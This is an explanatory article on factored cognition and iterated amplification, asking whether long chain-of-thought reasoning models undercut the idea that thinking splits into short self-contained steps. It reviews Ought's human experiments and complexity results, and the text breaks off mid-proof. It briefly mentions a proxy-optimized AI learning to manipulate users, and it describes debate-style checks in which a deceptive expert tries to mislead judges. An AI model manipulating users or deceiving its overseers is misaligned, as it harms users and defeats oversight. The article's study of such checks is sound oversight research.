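# Long chain-of-thought reasoning models as evidence against short-step decomposition

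## The claim that thinking can be cut into short, self-contained steps

Factored cognition is a research programme in AI safety that tests whether people or machines can do complex thinking as many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, named the programme and was running experiments on it by 2018. Much of the motivation came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, who had proposed a method of training AI systems that depends on splitting tasks this way. The programme and the training method both rest on the short-step assumption, the claim that many brief steps, each done with only a small part of the whole in view, can add up to intelligent work.

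Since 2024, the strongest AI systems have instead used a single language model that reasons at length, often for many thousands of words, with access to everything it has written so far as it writes each new word. Many people take the success of these models as evidence that the short-step assumption is false. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which of several claims they mean by that assumption.

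### Why Ought and Christiano wanted short steps

Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts with a thought experiment about a person who has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. The person can answer many questions this way, but probably not one about an unfamiliar branch of physics. In the next version, the person can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each and whose answers arrive immediately. If every copy then gets 100 copies of its own, there are 10,101 workers, including the original person, and they do about 2,500 hours of thinking. A third layer of copies brings the total to about 250,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work, although nobody has thought for longer than 15 minutes. Ought wanted to know what such a structure could and could not do.

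The workers are also handicapped by not knowing what the work is for. Ought (2018) described the pieces as "mostly context-free", with supervisors who do not know the big picture. *Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) gave the clearest definition: a sub-task is self-contained if someone can solve it without knowing the broader task. For example, a person should be able to do one piece of a hard physics problem without having seen the problem or knowing that it concerns physics. Ordinary teamwork is much looser, since an engineer who designs a battery for an electric car knows about the car.

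Researchers accept such a handicap because machine learning systems learn from examples to imitate or from judgments of their output, and people can supply neither for the hardest tasks. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. Human judgments of the designs may be poor, and each new data point about long-run results takes ten years to arrive. Developers then use something easy to measure instead, such as users' reported satisfaction, and a system optimized hard enough for that measure may learn to manipulate the users. Short tasks avoid this problem because, as one reader noted in a comment on Goldhaber and Evans, it is easier to get training data on what a human does over 10 minutes than over 10 years.

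Short tasks also let people supervise the reasoning, not just the result. Ought (2022) used the term "process-based" for systems in which people understand and supervise the individual steps, unlike outcome-based systems, which training shapes only through their final results. It called reducing long tasks to "independently meaningful" short ones the fundamental problem in building process-based systems.

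Some of Ought's work concerned checking answers rather than finding them. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* gives the example of a person deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. One expert says yes, another says no, and the person cannot tell who is right. But the person can read ten Reddit posts and judge which of two lists better reflects what the posts discuss. From small judgments like this, the person can work up to judging which factors matter, then how surgery and glasses compare on them, and finally the experts' answers. Ought called this factored evaluation. Only the checking has to be done in short steps, so an expert may have reached the answer in any way.

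### Iterated amplification

In Christiano's training scheme, iterated amplification, short steps produce the answers that a model is trained on. A person, H, works with several copies of a model, X. To answer a question Q, H asks a copy of X a subquestion, gets an answer, asks another, and after a fixed number of rounds combines the answers into an answer to Q. Christiano and colleagues call this team Amplify^H(X). They then train X to give directly the answers that the team reached slowly. The improved X joins H in a better team, whose answers train the next X.

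Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* puts the loop into one line of pseudocode:

A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

"Distill" means training a fast model to reproduce the work of a slow team. Cotra compares the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero used a slow search through possible moves to improve on a neural network's first guess, then trained the network to predict what the search would find.

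At the start X produces nonsense, so H can answer only the questions that need no help. X learns to answer those, and H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into ones X has mastered. The process repeats with harder and harder questions. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) says this works only if people can do very small pieces of a task, such as judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious, and can split larger pieces into smaller ones. OpenAI's example is defending a computer network, which a person might divide into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The piece on interaction is harder to separate from the others, because whoever does it needs to know what the other two workers found.

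Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, the model sees a fixed reshuffling σ of up to 64 items and must say where item x ends up after k reshuffles. The decomposition uses the identity

σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x)).

The question of where an item stands after 32 reshuffles can be split into where it stands after 16 and where an item starting from that place would stand after another 16. Answering the second question requires only the reshuffling rule and a starting place, not knowledge that there was a first question. Fully split up, the calculation takes 32 look-ups, but with a model that has already learned the 16-step case it takes two calls. Amplification learned all five puzzles almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers did, with about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that did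 the splitting, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples.

That procedure was a hand-written algorithm used in place of a person. The paper states that its experiments provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

Two features of the scheme matter for any argument from later systems. First, the splitting can be inefficient. If a team of ten copies does 10% better than one copy alone, training on the team's output can still improve the single copy. Second, the splitting serves only to produce training data. Christiano and colleagues expected that the trained model might solve tasks in a completely different way from the person, with heuristics that "treat the problem holistically". They counted this as a strength, because solving the parts of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering it whole.

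### One problem, solved in one trace and in separate calls

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. It writes one token at a time, and its context is everything it can read as it does so, including the question and its own earlier output. Many models do better on hard questions if they write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. The full chain from one run is a reasoning trace. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour led to a rewarded result.

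Suppose the question is this: a school has 23 boxes of 48 pencils and hands out 159 pencils; how many are left? A reasoning model might write a trace along these lines:

> 23 times 50 is 1,150, and 23 times 2 is 46, so 23 times 48 is 1,150 minus 46, or 1,104. Subtracting 159 leaves 945. Adding 159 back gives 1,104, so the subtraction is correct.

The same model can also do the work in separate calls, each with a fresh context:

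| Call | All that the model sees | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | What is 23 × 50? | 1,150 |
| 2 | What is 23 × 2? | 46 |
| 3 | What is 1,150 − 46? | 1,104 |
| 4 | What is 1,104 − 159? | 945 |

Each of these steps is self-contained. No call has any information about pencils or boxes. A pipeline is a program that people write to split a task into such calls and combine the results.

The arithmetic is identical, but the pipeline's designer had to decide before the first call to treat 48 as 50 minus 2, which the model did as it worked in the single trace. Errors are also harder to catch in the pipeline. If the model writes 1,114 for the product in the single trace, the boxes and the original numbers are still there, so it may catch the error if it rechecks. In the pipeline, the fourth call would receive only "1,114 − 159" and return 955, which is correct for that subtraction but wrong for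 the original problem. A pipeline can include a checking call, but only if its designer thought to add one.

In an intermediate arrangement, the model works for a while, writes the note "1,104 pencils in the boxes; 159 still to subtract", and loses everything else. It then begins a new stretch of reasoning with the original question and that note. The note is the carried state, the limited text that passes from one stretch to the next.

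When the model subtracted 159 from 1,104 in the single trace, all its earlier work was in its context, but the subtraction needed almost none of it. The length of a trace is therefore a poor measure of how much of it each step needs.

### Four versions of the assumption

The existence version of the claim is that some set of self-contained steps would solve a given hard task, whether or not anyone knows what the steps are. Without further conditions, this is nearly trivial, because a computer runs any program as a sequence of tiny operations, and clerks could carry out the same operations on paper without knowing what the program was for. But a clerk who only adds two digits could not notice that the program does harm. This is why Ought wanted pieces that mean something on their own, and why Goldhaber and Evans specified sub-tasks that people can interpret and that are easier than the original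 task.

The discovery version adds that someone can find the steps without first solving the problem by other means. That could be the system's designer or the system itself, since, as Ought remarked, splitting a task is also a task. Steps can exist and still be very hard to find. A published proof is often a series of lemmas that a reader can check separately, but the mathematician may have needed years of failed attempts to find which lemmas to prove. Cotra listed a strong form of the discovery version among the conditions for amplification to succeed. It holds that at least some human experts, given enough time, memory and assistants as able as themselves, could eventually solve anything that an arbitrarily intelligent system could. Ought was gathering evidence on this when Cotra wrote.

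The competition version of the claim is that short steps match other methods in cost and quality. The commenter who contrasted 10 minutes with 10 years also explained why this matters for safety: if splitting the work leaves a system well behind its rivals, developers will have strong incentives to build the rivals. Costs can arise both in training and in use. Cotra reports that Christiano aimed for competitive costs in use, which is plausible because the end product is one ordinary trained model. Cotra treats the cost of training as a more open question. By contrast, a pipeline that makes thousands of calls for every question incurs the cost of those calls every time someone uses it.

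The carried-state version drops the requirement that steps be self-contained. Each step is still bounded in length, but the worker sees the question and a limited note from whoever came before. Ought's relay game, in which programmers took ten-minute turns on shared notes and code and solved few of the problems, had roughly this form. The carried-state version is the weaker claim, since a worker who can manage without a note can ignore it. It is also less useful to a supervisor, because a note can carry a plan from step to step, and a supervisor who approves each step separately may miss where the sequence is heading. If the note is short and legible, the supervisor can at least read everything that passes between the steps.

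| Version | Prediction about long-reasoning models | Finding that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existence: self-contained steps would solve the task | Someone could, at least in hindsight, rewrite a successful trace as self-contained, meaningful pieces | Steps that still need most of the earlier work after every attempt to rewrite them |
| Discovery: someone can find those steps | A person or model can pose the useful subquestions without having worked through the whole problem | Useful subquestions that appear only after long work in one context |
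| Competition: short steps match other methods on cost and quality | At equal cost, separate calls do about as well as one long trace | One long trace wins clearly at equal cost, against well-designed calls |
| Carried state: bounded steps suffice if each receives a limited note | A model loses little when a short note replaces most of its history | Accuracy falls sharply even with good notes and training in their use |

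A single result can support one version of the claim in this table without settling another. If a model keeps its accuracy with nearly all of its history deleted, that supports the carried-state version but doesn't show whether someone unfamiliar with the problem could have done any of the steps.

### The argument from long-reasoning models

Written out as premises, the case against the short-step assumption runs as follows.

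1. If self-contained short steps were enough for difficult thinking, systems built from them would match the best systems. (Weak.)
2. Since 2024 the best systems have been single models that reason at length in one growing context, and systems built from short calls have not matched them.
3. The long-reasoning models succeed because their later steps draw on a large part of what came before. (Weak.)
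4. Therefore difficult thinking does not divide into self-contained short steps.
5. Therefore safety proposals that rely on such a division will fail, or will produce much less capable systems. (Weak.)

The second premise, a claim about the historical record, is broadly right, though it needs a qualification for agents that hand parts of their work to fresh copies of a model. Most of the argument's problems are in its other parts.

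Premise 1 is an inference from the success of long-reasoning models to the failure of short-step decomposition. Developers trained the long-reasoning models end to end, so reward for a right answer could shape every part of the trace, while people wrote most decomposition pipelines by hand around models with no special training for the role. A performance gap between the two might come from the training or from a larger token budget, and have little to do with whether the work can be divided into short steps. Even a fair comparison would bear mainly on the competition version of the claim, because a method can be slower and more expensive than its rival and still reach the answer.

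Premise 3 omits the possibility that a long trace consists of separable parts, as in the pencil problem on a small scale. A trace of 50,000 tokens could be a thousand short calculations, each using two or three earlier results, or a single argument in which every sentence depends on all the others. We can't tell which it is from its length or a benchmark score. We would have to work out which steps use which, or remove the earlier text and see what happens.

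Extending the argument to safety proposals leaves a different gap. Iterated amplification uses decomposition to produce training data and then drops it, so a trained model that reasons in one unbroken stretch is no counterexample. Factored evaluation requires only that people can check an answer in short steps. Long reasoning models still pose some difficulty for both proposals. Amplification needs a team of copies to do better than a single copy, so once a single copy can reason for hours, a person's way of splitting the task has to improve on that. The copies in the team could also reason for hours, but they would then no longer be doing ten-minute pieces of work that a person could demonstrate or check, which was much of the original reason for wanting short steps.

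So the argument is strongest as a claim about competition. If one long context outperforms many short ones with the same compute, then anyone who insists on short steps gets a less capable system, and the worry about incentives fully applies.

### Subproblems in ordinary thought

Defenders of decomposition could reply that all thinking already works this way. Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, observed that ordinary thought constantly produces subproblems. Someone who wonders what to give a friend for Christmas soon asks what the friend's hobbies are, or what the friend has complained about lately. Harth concluded that coming to understand a problem itself uses factored cognition. If so, a long reasoning trace would be an example of decomposition, not evidence against it.

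But factored cognition also requires each subproblem to make sense to someone who hasn't seen the rest of the thinking. The person who asks about the friend's hobbies already knows the friend and can consider the answer alongside their other thoughts. Harth, who ended up sceptical of the programme, identified two losses when separate workers replace one thinker. Workers have to put every insight into text, both when they ask and when they answer, so knowledge that people learn from many examples and cannot easily put into words is hard to pass on. And a worker with an hour can go back and forth between asking and answering only a limited number of times.

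Harth gave a rough model of why the number of rounds matters. Suppose that better understanding leads to better questions, so that each answer adds a fixed fraction c to the understanding already reached. Starting from 1, understanding after t rounds is

f(t) = (1 + c)^t.

When c is 0.1, ten rounds give about 2.6 and a hundred rounds give nearly 13,800. In this model, no number of excellent assistants can make up for a worker having to stop after ten rounds. The worker could also ask an assistant what to ask next, but Harth answered that a good reply depends on what the worker has understood so far, all of which the worker would have to write down. The model is based on introspection, and its conclusion depends on the assumption that an answer is worth more to someone who already understands more. It is also a much stronger objection to self-contained steps than to steps that carry state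 forward, since a good enough note would let the next worker start from the understanding already reached.

Harth's observation is therefore weaker support for short steps than it first seems. Reasoning traces contain many lines such as "first find the total number of pencils", and each one marks a subproblem. But the line may not contain enough information to solve that subproblem. Someone who had read only the line about pencils could not find the total, because the line leaves out how many boxes there are.

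## Experiments with people who each work for a few minutes

Ought tested the short-step assumption on people because the language models of the time could not do open-ended reasoning. It ran two kinds of experiment. In the relay, each worker saw the whole problem and everything earlier workers had left behind. The tree-structured experiments were much closer to what factored cognition requires, because each worker saw one sub-question and little else.

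### Programming in ten-minute turns

The relay ran from September to November 2018 on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that require some mathematics and a working program. One of the simpler problems asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players, working alone, would need 20 to 90 minutes for a problem. The first player received only the problem. Each player had ten minutes with the shared notes and code before the next took over, and the relay continued until someone's answer passed the website's automatic check.

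The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems, built chains of more than five people on 25 of them, and solved four in 48 hours of total work. This result is less bad than it looks, because they spent an average of only 72 minutes on each problem, and one capable person might have needed that long anyway. Some chains may have failed only because too few people joined them.

That can't explain the failure of the longest chain, in which 41 players worked for a total of nearly seven hours. The task was to count numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. The players' program recorded which digits a number had used, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused, and it was still there when the last player finished. Goldhaber and Evans thought this error had probably contributed to the failure, since the program was too complicated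 for anyone to find the error in ten minutes. On another problem, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by about a hundred-millionth, which counted as unsolved.

One player later described opening some problems and finding ten pages of notes on everything others had tried, with no clear next step. Reading the problem and the notes could use up the whole turn. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a specific task. On one problem, the team needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Ought found that it helped when players spent part of their turn preparing for the next turn, by restating the problem more simply or marking which tasks were ready to start.

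Goldhaber and Evans said only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than ordinary work on problems like these. They did not conclude that relay work is much less efficient, because they had made no rigorous comparison, most of their relay times came from problems that nobody finished, and players might have become better at splitting up the work with practice. Ought added that some players could not have solved the problems alone either, so a chain might have failed only because its players lacked skill.

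A later experiment had a comparison group and started with the work already divided. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, Aghayi and LaToza had 28 developers build part of an online shop in four-hour sessions. Half worked alone in the usual way, and the rest formed two teams of seven. Each team member received a single function with a description of what it should do, and had 15 minutes to add and test one missing behaviour without seeing the rest of the code. Individual developers got less done this way, by a factor of 1.3, but a team of seven produced 5.76 times as much as one developer working alone, with no significant difference in code quality.

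The sample was only two teams, and Aghayi and LaToza did not count the effort of designing the split. Their result is good evidence that self-contained steps exist for a routine program, but it doesn't show how hard it is to find such steps for a problem that nobody has yet understood, which was the difficulty the relay players faced.

### One sub-question at a time

With Ought's Mosaic software, a worker could answer a question or write sub-questions for other workers, who saw only those sub-questions. In late 2018 Ought held seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, they worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, and usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at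 least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few.

Ought was nonetheless confident that its participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition was neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard, though it suspected that the sessions had not reached the hardest part of the problem. It also came to think that a time limit was the wrong constraint, because 90-second turns made people frantic. A limit on how much each worker could read and write, such as 400 characters, would force people to split the work without rushing them.

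The size of the trees remained a problem. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), splitting any task of interesting complexity took an extremely large tree of work, which was one reason Ought switched in March 2019 to factored evaluation, in which people split up only the checking of answers. In the new experiments, a judge who could read at most 650 characters chose between two answers to a question about a music review. One answer came from an honest expert and the other from an expert trying to deceive the judge. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions, and for each question a new judge decided in the same way which expert's reply to believe.

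These trees also grew, and one ran for more than two months without reaching an answer, after 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments to 22 people. Ought had expected good questioning strategies to emerge as people tried to win, but both participants and its own staff had difficulty devising them. Many of the tactics people tried were specific to this game. Ought concluded that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably. The difficulty of devising strategies is more discouraging than the slow pace for the claim that someone can find the right steps, because these people had months to practise.

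Ought (2020) next tried a smaller test in which experts wrote out the whole argument in advance. One expert read a Roger Ebert film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert picked out quotations that undermined the argument. Judges saw one step each and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed. The experiment produced 2,722 judgments.

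| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim split into subclaims, each with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51%. Ought picked the cut-offs behind these figures after seeing the data, aiming to accept few false claims, and two other settings it tried reduced the accuracy of the split arguments to 59% and 55%. The judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the results depended a lot on how Ought combined their estimates. The results also don't show that splitting a claim into subclaims worked better than just showing judges some quotations.

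Some of the mistakes came from what the judges could not see. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", and the reviewer meant immature adults. Evidence of their age was scattered through the review (one was a college graduate), and it was hard to fit into a quotation of 200 characters. Ought expressed the problem in probabilities. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full text, then for claims like this one

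P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

A judge who reasons perfectly from q will still accept the claim.

In other cases the judges had the information they needed but overlooked it. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the reviewer was excited because of the politics. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history.

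In Ought's list of its work on factored cognition, this January 2020 report is the last on experiments with people. The later entries, from 2022, are a software library and a tutorial for writing programs that make many calls to language models.

### Why splitting might fail in general

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thought the relay's outcome was predictable from ordinary working life. In 2022 Wentworth argued that people are bad at dividing up mental work, and that this is visible in any company with more than a dozen employees. For example, when a business owner and a lawyer draw up a contract together, the owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law. Both want a good contract, but an owner who also knew the law would usually write a better one. Wentworth had seen the same problem with product designers and engineers. Businesses have had strong financial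 reasons to solve it for centuries, but they have no general solution.

Wentworth accepted that some work, such as assembly-line work, divides well. The objection is that a safety proposal built on splitting needs nearly everything to divide, including the sub-questions of sub-questions, and a single piece that people cannot split without losing something crucial could ruin the result. In large trees of sub-questions, even honest workers might also pass up whatever they find most convincing, so that the most persuasive messages reach the top, and these may not be true.

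Wentworth called the argument a deliberately uncharitable rant, and it describes the relay more harshly than the published account does. A participant had told Wentworth that the notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn. But Goldhaber and Evans describe at least one solved problem in which three players built quickly on each other's work.

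Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, offered a reason why splitting might fail. He argued that a person's understanding consists of a vast number of small routines, most of them idle until a situation makes them relevant. A programmer can rely on the rough rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac because other routines become active when a possible exception appears, such as a file path. Byrnes compared this to a team meeting where someone listens quietly until a colleague proposes an idea that the listener tried last week and knows will fail. In factored cognition, the listener would have given a report at the start and left before the idea came up.

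Byrnes had also worked on engineering teams of about ten people, who had to constantly explain things to each other until their understanding overlapped heavily. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, and only someone who knew about both would think of it. Byrnes expected such a project to collapse if the ten were replaced with a hundred people who each spent a tenth of the time on it.

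### Small trees, and workers who are copies

Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, had expected the relay to go badly but still thought factored cognition might work. Before anyone had played, Shah predicted that on one Project Euler problem the relay would take more than 50 times as long as a single person, or over 1,500 players. Shah did not expect a small group of people to solve hard problems this way without additional tricks, and doubted that Ought expected it either. Ought had talked from early on about much larger trees, in which software would do most of the work by reusing steps that people had shown it. In Ought's small demonstration of this in 2018, a person worked through two short expressions in a minimal programming language, and the software could then evaluate any other expression in that language without help.

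The trees in Christiano's scheme would be even larger. If each worker can ask two sub-questions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a tree of about 2^100 workers, or roughly 10^30. Shah thought that a tree of that size could use methods closer to brute force than to anything an individual does. Wentworth replied that organisations seem to get worse as they grow, and that anyone who expects the trend to reverse at enormous sizes needs a reason. Experiments with a few dozen people can't show that such large trees would fail, but they give little support to the idea that they would work.

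Shah also replied that companies employ people with their own ambitions, whereas copies of one AI system might all simply be trying to do the task. Wei Dai pointed out that economists' standard explanations of inefficient organisations depend on people wanting different things. Wentworth answered that start-ups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another commenter described a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic, where people spent hours each week negotiating rules until they agreed to charge each other a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection. The housemates trusted each other completely, but they had still found it hard to know how much a rule would burden the others.

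Shah thought the relay players could have done much better with a protocol agreed in advance. Training people in an elaborate procedure for dividing work takes more effort with each added person, but if every worker is a copy of the same model, developers need to establish the procedure only once. Wentworth was more receptive to this point and accepted the difference between people and AI, adding that anyone relying on it should make it central to their proposal and test it on people first.

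### What carries over to language models

A language model can read ten pages in seconds, so it would mostly avoid the relay player's trouble with long notes. Copies of one model also don't vary in skill as the volunteers did, and each could reread the entire program before changing a line. We can therefore learn little from the delays in Ought's experiments about how much splitting would slow a model, since participants spent much of their time reading, typing and finding their place. But fast reading also weakens the case for frequent handovers, because a model that can take in all the notes could just as well have continued the work itself.

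The film-review results are more informative because those judges were limited by how much text they saw. A model given only the two quotations about the activists could not know their age. A model might do better in cases like the one about the film banned in China, where a judge could have noticed that evidence was missing. Ought reviewed nine false claims that its judges had accepted under one setting and found that the judges had overlooked a gap in the evidence in eight of them. More careful readers would probably have caught some of these. Better readers would help less with six of the 12 true claims that the judges had rejected, because those six rested on evidence too ambiguous or indirect to fit into a small tree.

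Byrnes's objection changes when the workers are copies of one model. Every copy has the same knowledge, so every call has all the watching routines, including the one for file paths on Windows. But a copy may lack the cue, because the file path might be in a piece of the work that another copy received. Whether this matters depends on how often a step needs a cue from a distant part of the work, and we can't learn how often that happens in a model's reasoning from an experiment on people reading 650 characters at a time. Models can at least do useful work under the same isolation. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, models that answered sub-questions in separate contexts kept some of the benefit of a chain of thought.

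## What theorems say about reasoning with a small context

Researchers can define a language model precisely enough to prove what it could and could not compute, however well it was trained. Some of these theorems explain why a long chain of thought helps. Others show that a model can carry out a computation even when its context is far too small to hold all of it.

### Why written steps add power

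Nearly all current language models are transformers, which choose each new token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. A layer can process every word at once, but only after the layer below has finished. The number of operations that can run in sequence is therefore the same for a question of ten words as for one of ten thousand. This matters when each operation needs the result of the last. Suppose a coin is under one of five cups, and the question lists 500 swaps of the cups. The obvious method is to follow the swaps in order. Complexity theorists believe that no fixed number of layers is enough to do this for lists of every length. A model that writes down the coin's position after each swap avoids the problem, because every token it writes becomes input for another pass through all the layers.

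Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it can write before answering. With none, it can solve only problems in a small class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, the transformer gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the position of the coin. And if it can grow as any polynomial in the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. The positive results come from the relation

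TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)).

Here n is the length of the question. The left side is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. The right side is the set of problems that a transformer can solve with t(n) intermediate tokens.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for circuits: with T intermediate steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of size T can. They also trained models on three kinds of serial problem, including composing a series of permutations, and found that chain of thought greatly improved accuracy, especially in models with few layers. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still put transformers without a chain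 of thought inside TC⁰, while an unlimited chain lets them simulate any Turing machine.

The negative results depend on widely accepted conjectures about complexity classes. The positive results assume an idealised form of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to look up earlier text. They show only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

Although a model writes each token of a chain of thought in one brief pass, that pass can draw on all the earlier work, unlike a short step that sees only a small part of it. In Merrill and Sabharwal's definition, the transformer can attend to everything before the current token, and the proofs use this ability. A typical proof has the transformer write one token for each step of a Turing machine, a device with a movable head that reads and writes symbols on a tape. To take the next step, the transformer finds the head's position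 by adding up all the movements it has recorded so far, and then needs only the symbol at that position. A worker who had lost the first half of the record would get the sum wrong and read the wrong symbol, although a note giving the head's position and the contents of the tape would make up for the loss.

So the theorems on length establish that some problems need many steps in sequence. They don't establish that each step needs a long context.

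### One long chain against many short ones

Instead of running one long chain, a developer could spend the same computation on many short chains and let them vote. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) showed that matching one long chain can take exponentially many short ones. In its task, the model receives a shuffled list of links between numbered points. A starting point is connected to exactly one of two end points, and the model has to say which, so guessing is right 50% of the time.

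In the simplest case the network is two separate lines, each L links long. Mirtaheri and colleagues assumed that a model can look up the neighbours of only one point at a time. With L − 1 look-ups it can always find the answer, but with (L − 2)/2 or fewer it is right exactly half the time. A short chain of thought that stops partway along a line gives no information about where the line ends, so a vote among a million of them is also right only half the time.

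A harder network has d stages between start and end, each with a short route of l links and a long one of 2l. Nothing at the junction shows which is which. A chain that explores outwards from the start with a little more than 2ld look-ups will almost certainly reach the end when d is large. The average route through a stage is 1.5l links, so a chain with clearly fewer than 1.5ld look-ups must happen to take the short route at most of the junctions. Its advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially as d grows, and the number of short chains needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially. This holds even though the shortest path is only ld links long.

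They then trained small four-layer transformers on similar networks with dead ends added. At a depth of five stages, a model that had learned to search and backtrack solved every problem, while one trained only on examples of shortest paths never produced a valid path. The second model could not tell the routes apart in advance, so its chance of success in one attempt was about 1 in 768, the chance of guessing right at every junction. Three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. They needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than chance, and extra votes helped only after that.

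The experiments also showed how training might produce long chains. Mirtaheri and colleagues took a model trained on examples of direct paths and trained it further on its own successful attempts, some of which backtracked, unlike the examples. On networks of depth three, the share of attempts with a valid path rose from 21% to 92% in four rounds, and the chains became longer.

However, the short chains in this comparison are separate attempts at the whole problem, and none can use what another has found. Factored cognition allows workers to pass on results. One worker could list the neighbours of point 29 and give the next worker that list along with the points already visited. The theorem assumes that each step looks up the neighbours of a single point, which is this sort of small local step. The result is therefore strong evidence against replacing a long sequence with independent short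 ones, but it provides little evidence about a long sequence of short steps with good notes. Mirtaheri and colleagues also had no proof that transformers obey the look-up assumption, and they found that beyond a certain length, adding more chains was a better use of computation than making them longer.

A longer chain also isn't usually better for a given question. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares chains that the same model wrote for the same question. The shortest chain was right more often than the longest, by up to 34.5 percentage points. A hard problem may need a long chain, but if a chain is unusually long for its problem, the model may have got lost.

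### A model that calls itself

A long sequence of steps doesn't have to stay in one context. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, studied what happens when a model can start a fresh copy of itself on a subproblem. Their recursive model adds two rules to an ordinary language model:

- **Call.** The model writes a question between two special markers. The system pauses the current context and opens a new one that contains only the question.
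- **Return.** When the copy has an answer, it writes the answer between another pair of markers. The system deletes the copy's context, adds the answer to the paused one, and lets the original model continue.

A copy can make calls of its own, so several contexts can be paused at once while only the newest is active. Yang and colleagues call the total length of all the contexts, paused and active, the global space, and the length of the longest one the local space. Only the local space has to fit in the model's context window, because paused contexts can sit in ordinary storage. The model chooses the subproblems in this system, unlike in pipelines that people write by hand.

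They then asked what a model can solve if each context is limited to about S tokens, where S is at least the length of the input.

| Method | What it can solve with contexts of size S | If S can be any polynomial in the input's length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain chain of thought | Anything that takes about S steps, and nothing that takes much more than S² | P |
| Summaries that replace the history | Anything that needs about S units of memory | PSPACE |
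| Calls nested to any depth | Anything that takes a number of steps exponential in S | EXPTIME |

A plain chain of thought fills the context because every step adds a token, and summarizing frees space. A computation with a small memory can run for a very long time, since S bits can have 2^S different contents, and a model that keeps summarizing can follow it to the end. But each summary has to include everything in the memory at that moment. Nested calls remove this requirement because the model can recompute any part of the memory when it needs it. Complexity theorists widely believe that each class in the right-hand column is larger than the one above it.

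If calls can nest only to a fixed depth, they let a model solve no more than summaries do. Many working systems let a model hand parts of a task to subagents, which are separate runs with fresh contexts, but don't let the subagents delegate further. In this theory, such a system has no more power than a single model that summarizes well, though it may be faster or easier to build. Yang and colleagues also proved that a more elaborate controlling program, with several models and tools, can't do better than the two simple rules for the same context size and depth, unless the tools add computing power.

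### A computation of a million steps

The proof of the result on nested calls shows how to turn any computation into self-contained questions. Suppose a Turing machine runs for 2^20 (1,048,576) steps. At each step, it reads the symbol under its head. A fixed table maps that symbol and the machine's current internal state to what it writes, which way it moves, and its next state.

A plain chain of thought with one token per step would need a context of more than a million tokens. With summaries, the context has to hold the tape's contents, which might be a few dozen symbols but could be hundreds of thousands if the machine has kept writing to new cells.

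The recursive model never writes out the tape. To answer "What is in cell 37 at time 1,000,000?", for example, it proceeds as follows.

1. It asks where the head was at time 999,999.
2. If the head was at some other cell, the last step can't have changed cell 37. The model asks what was in cell 37 at time 999,999 and returns the same answer.
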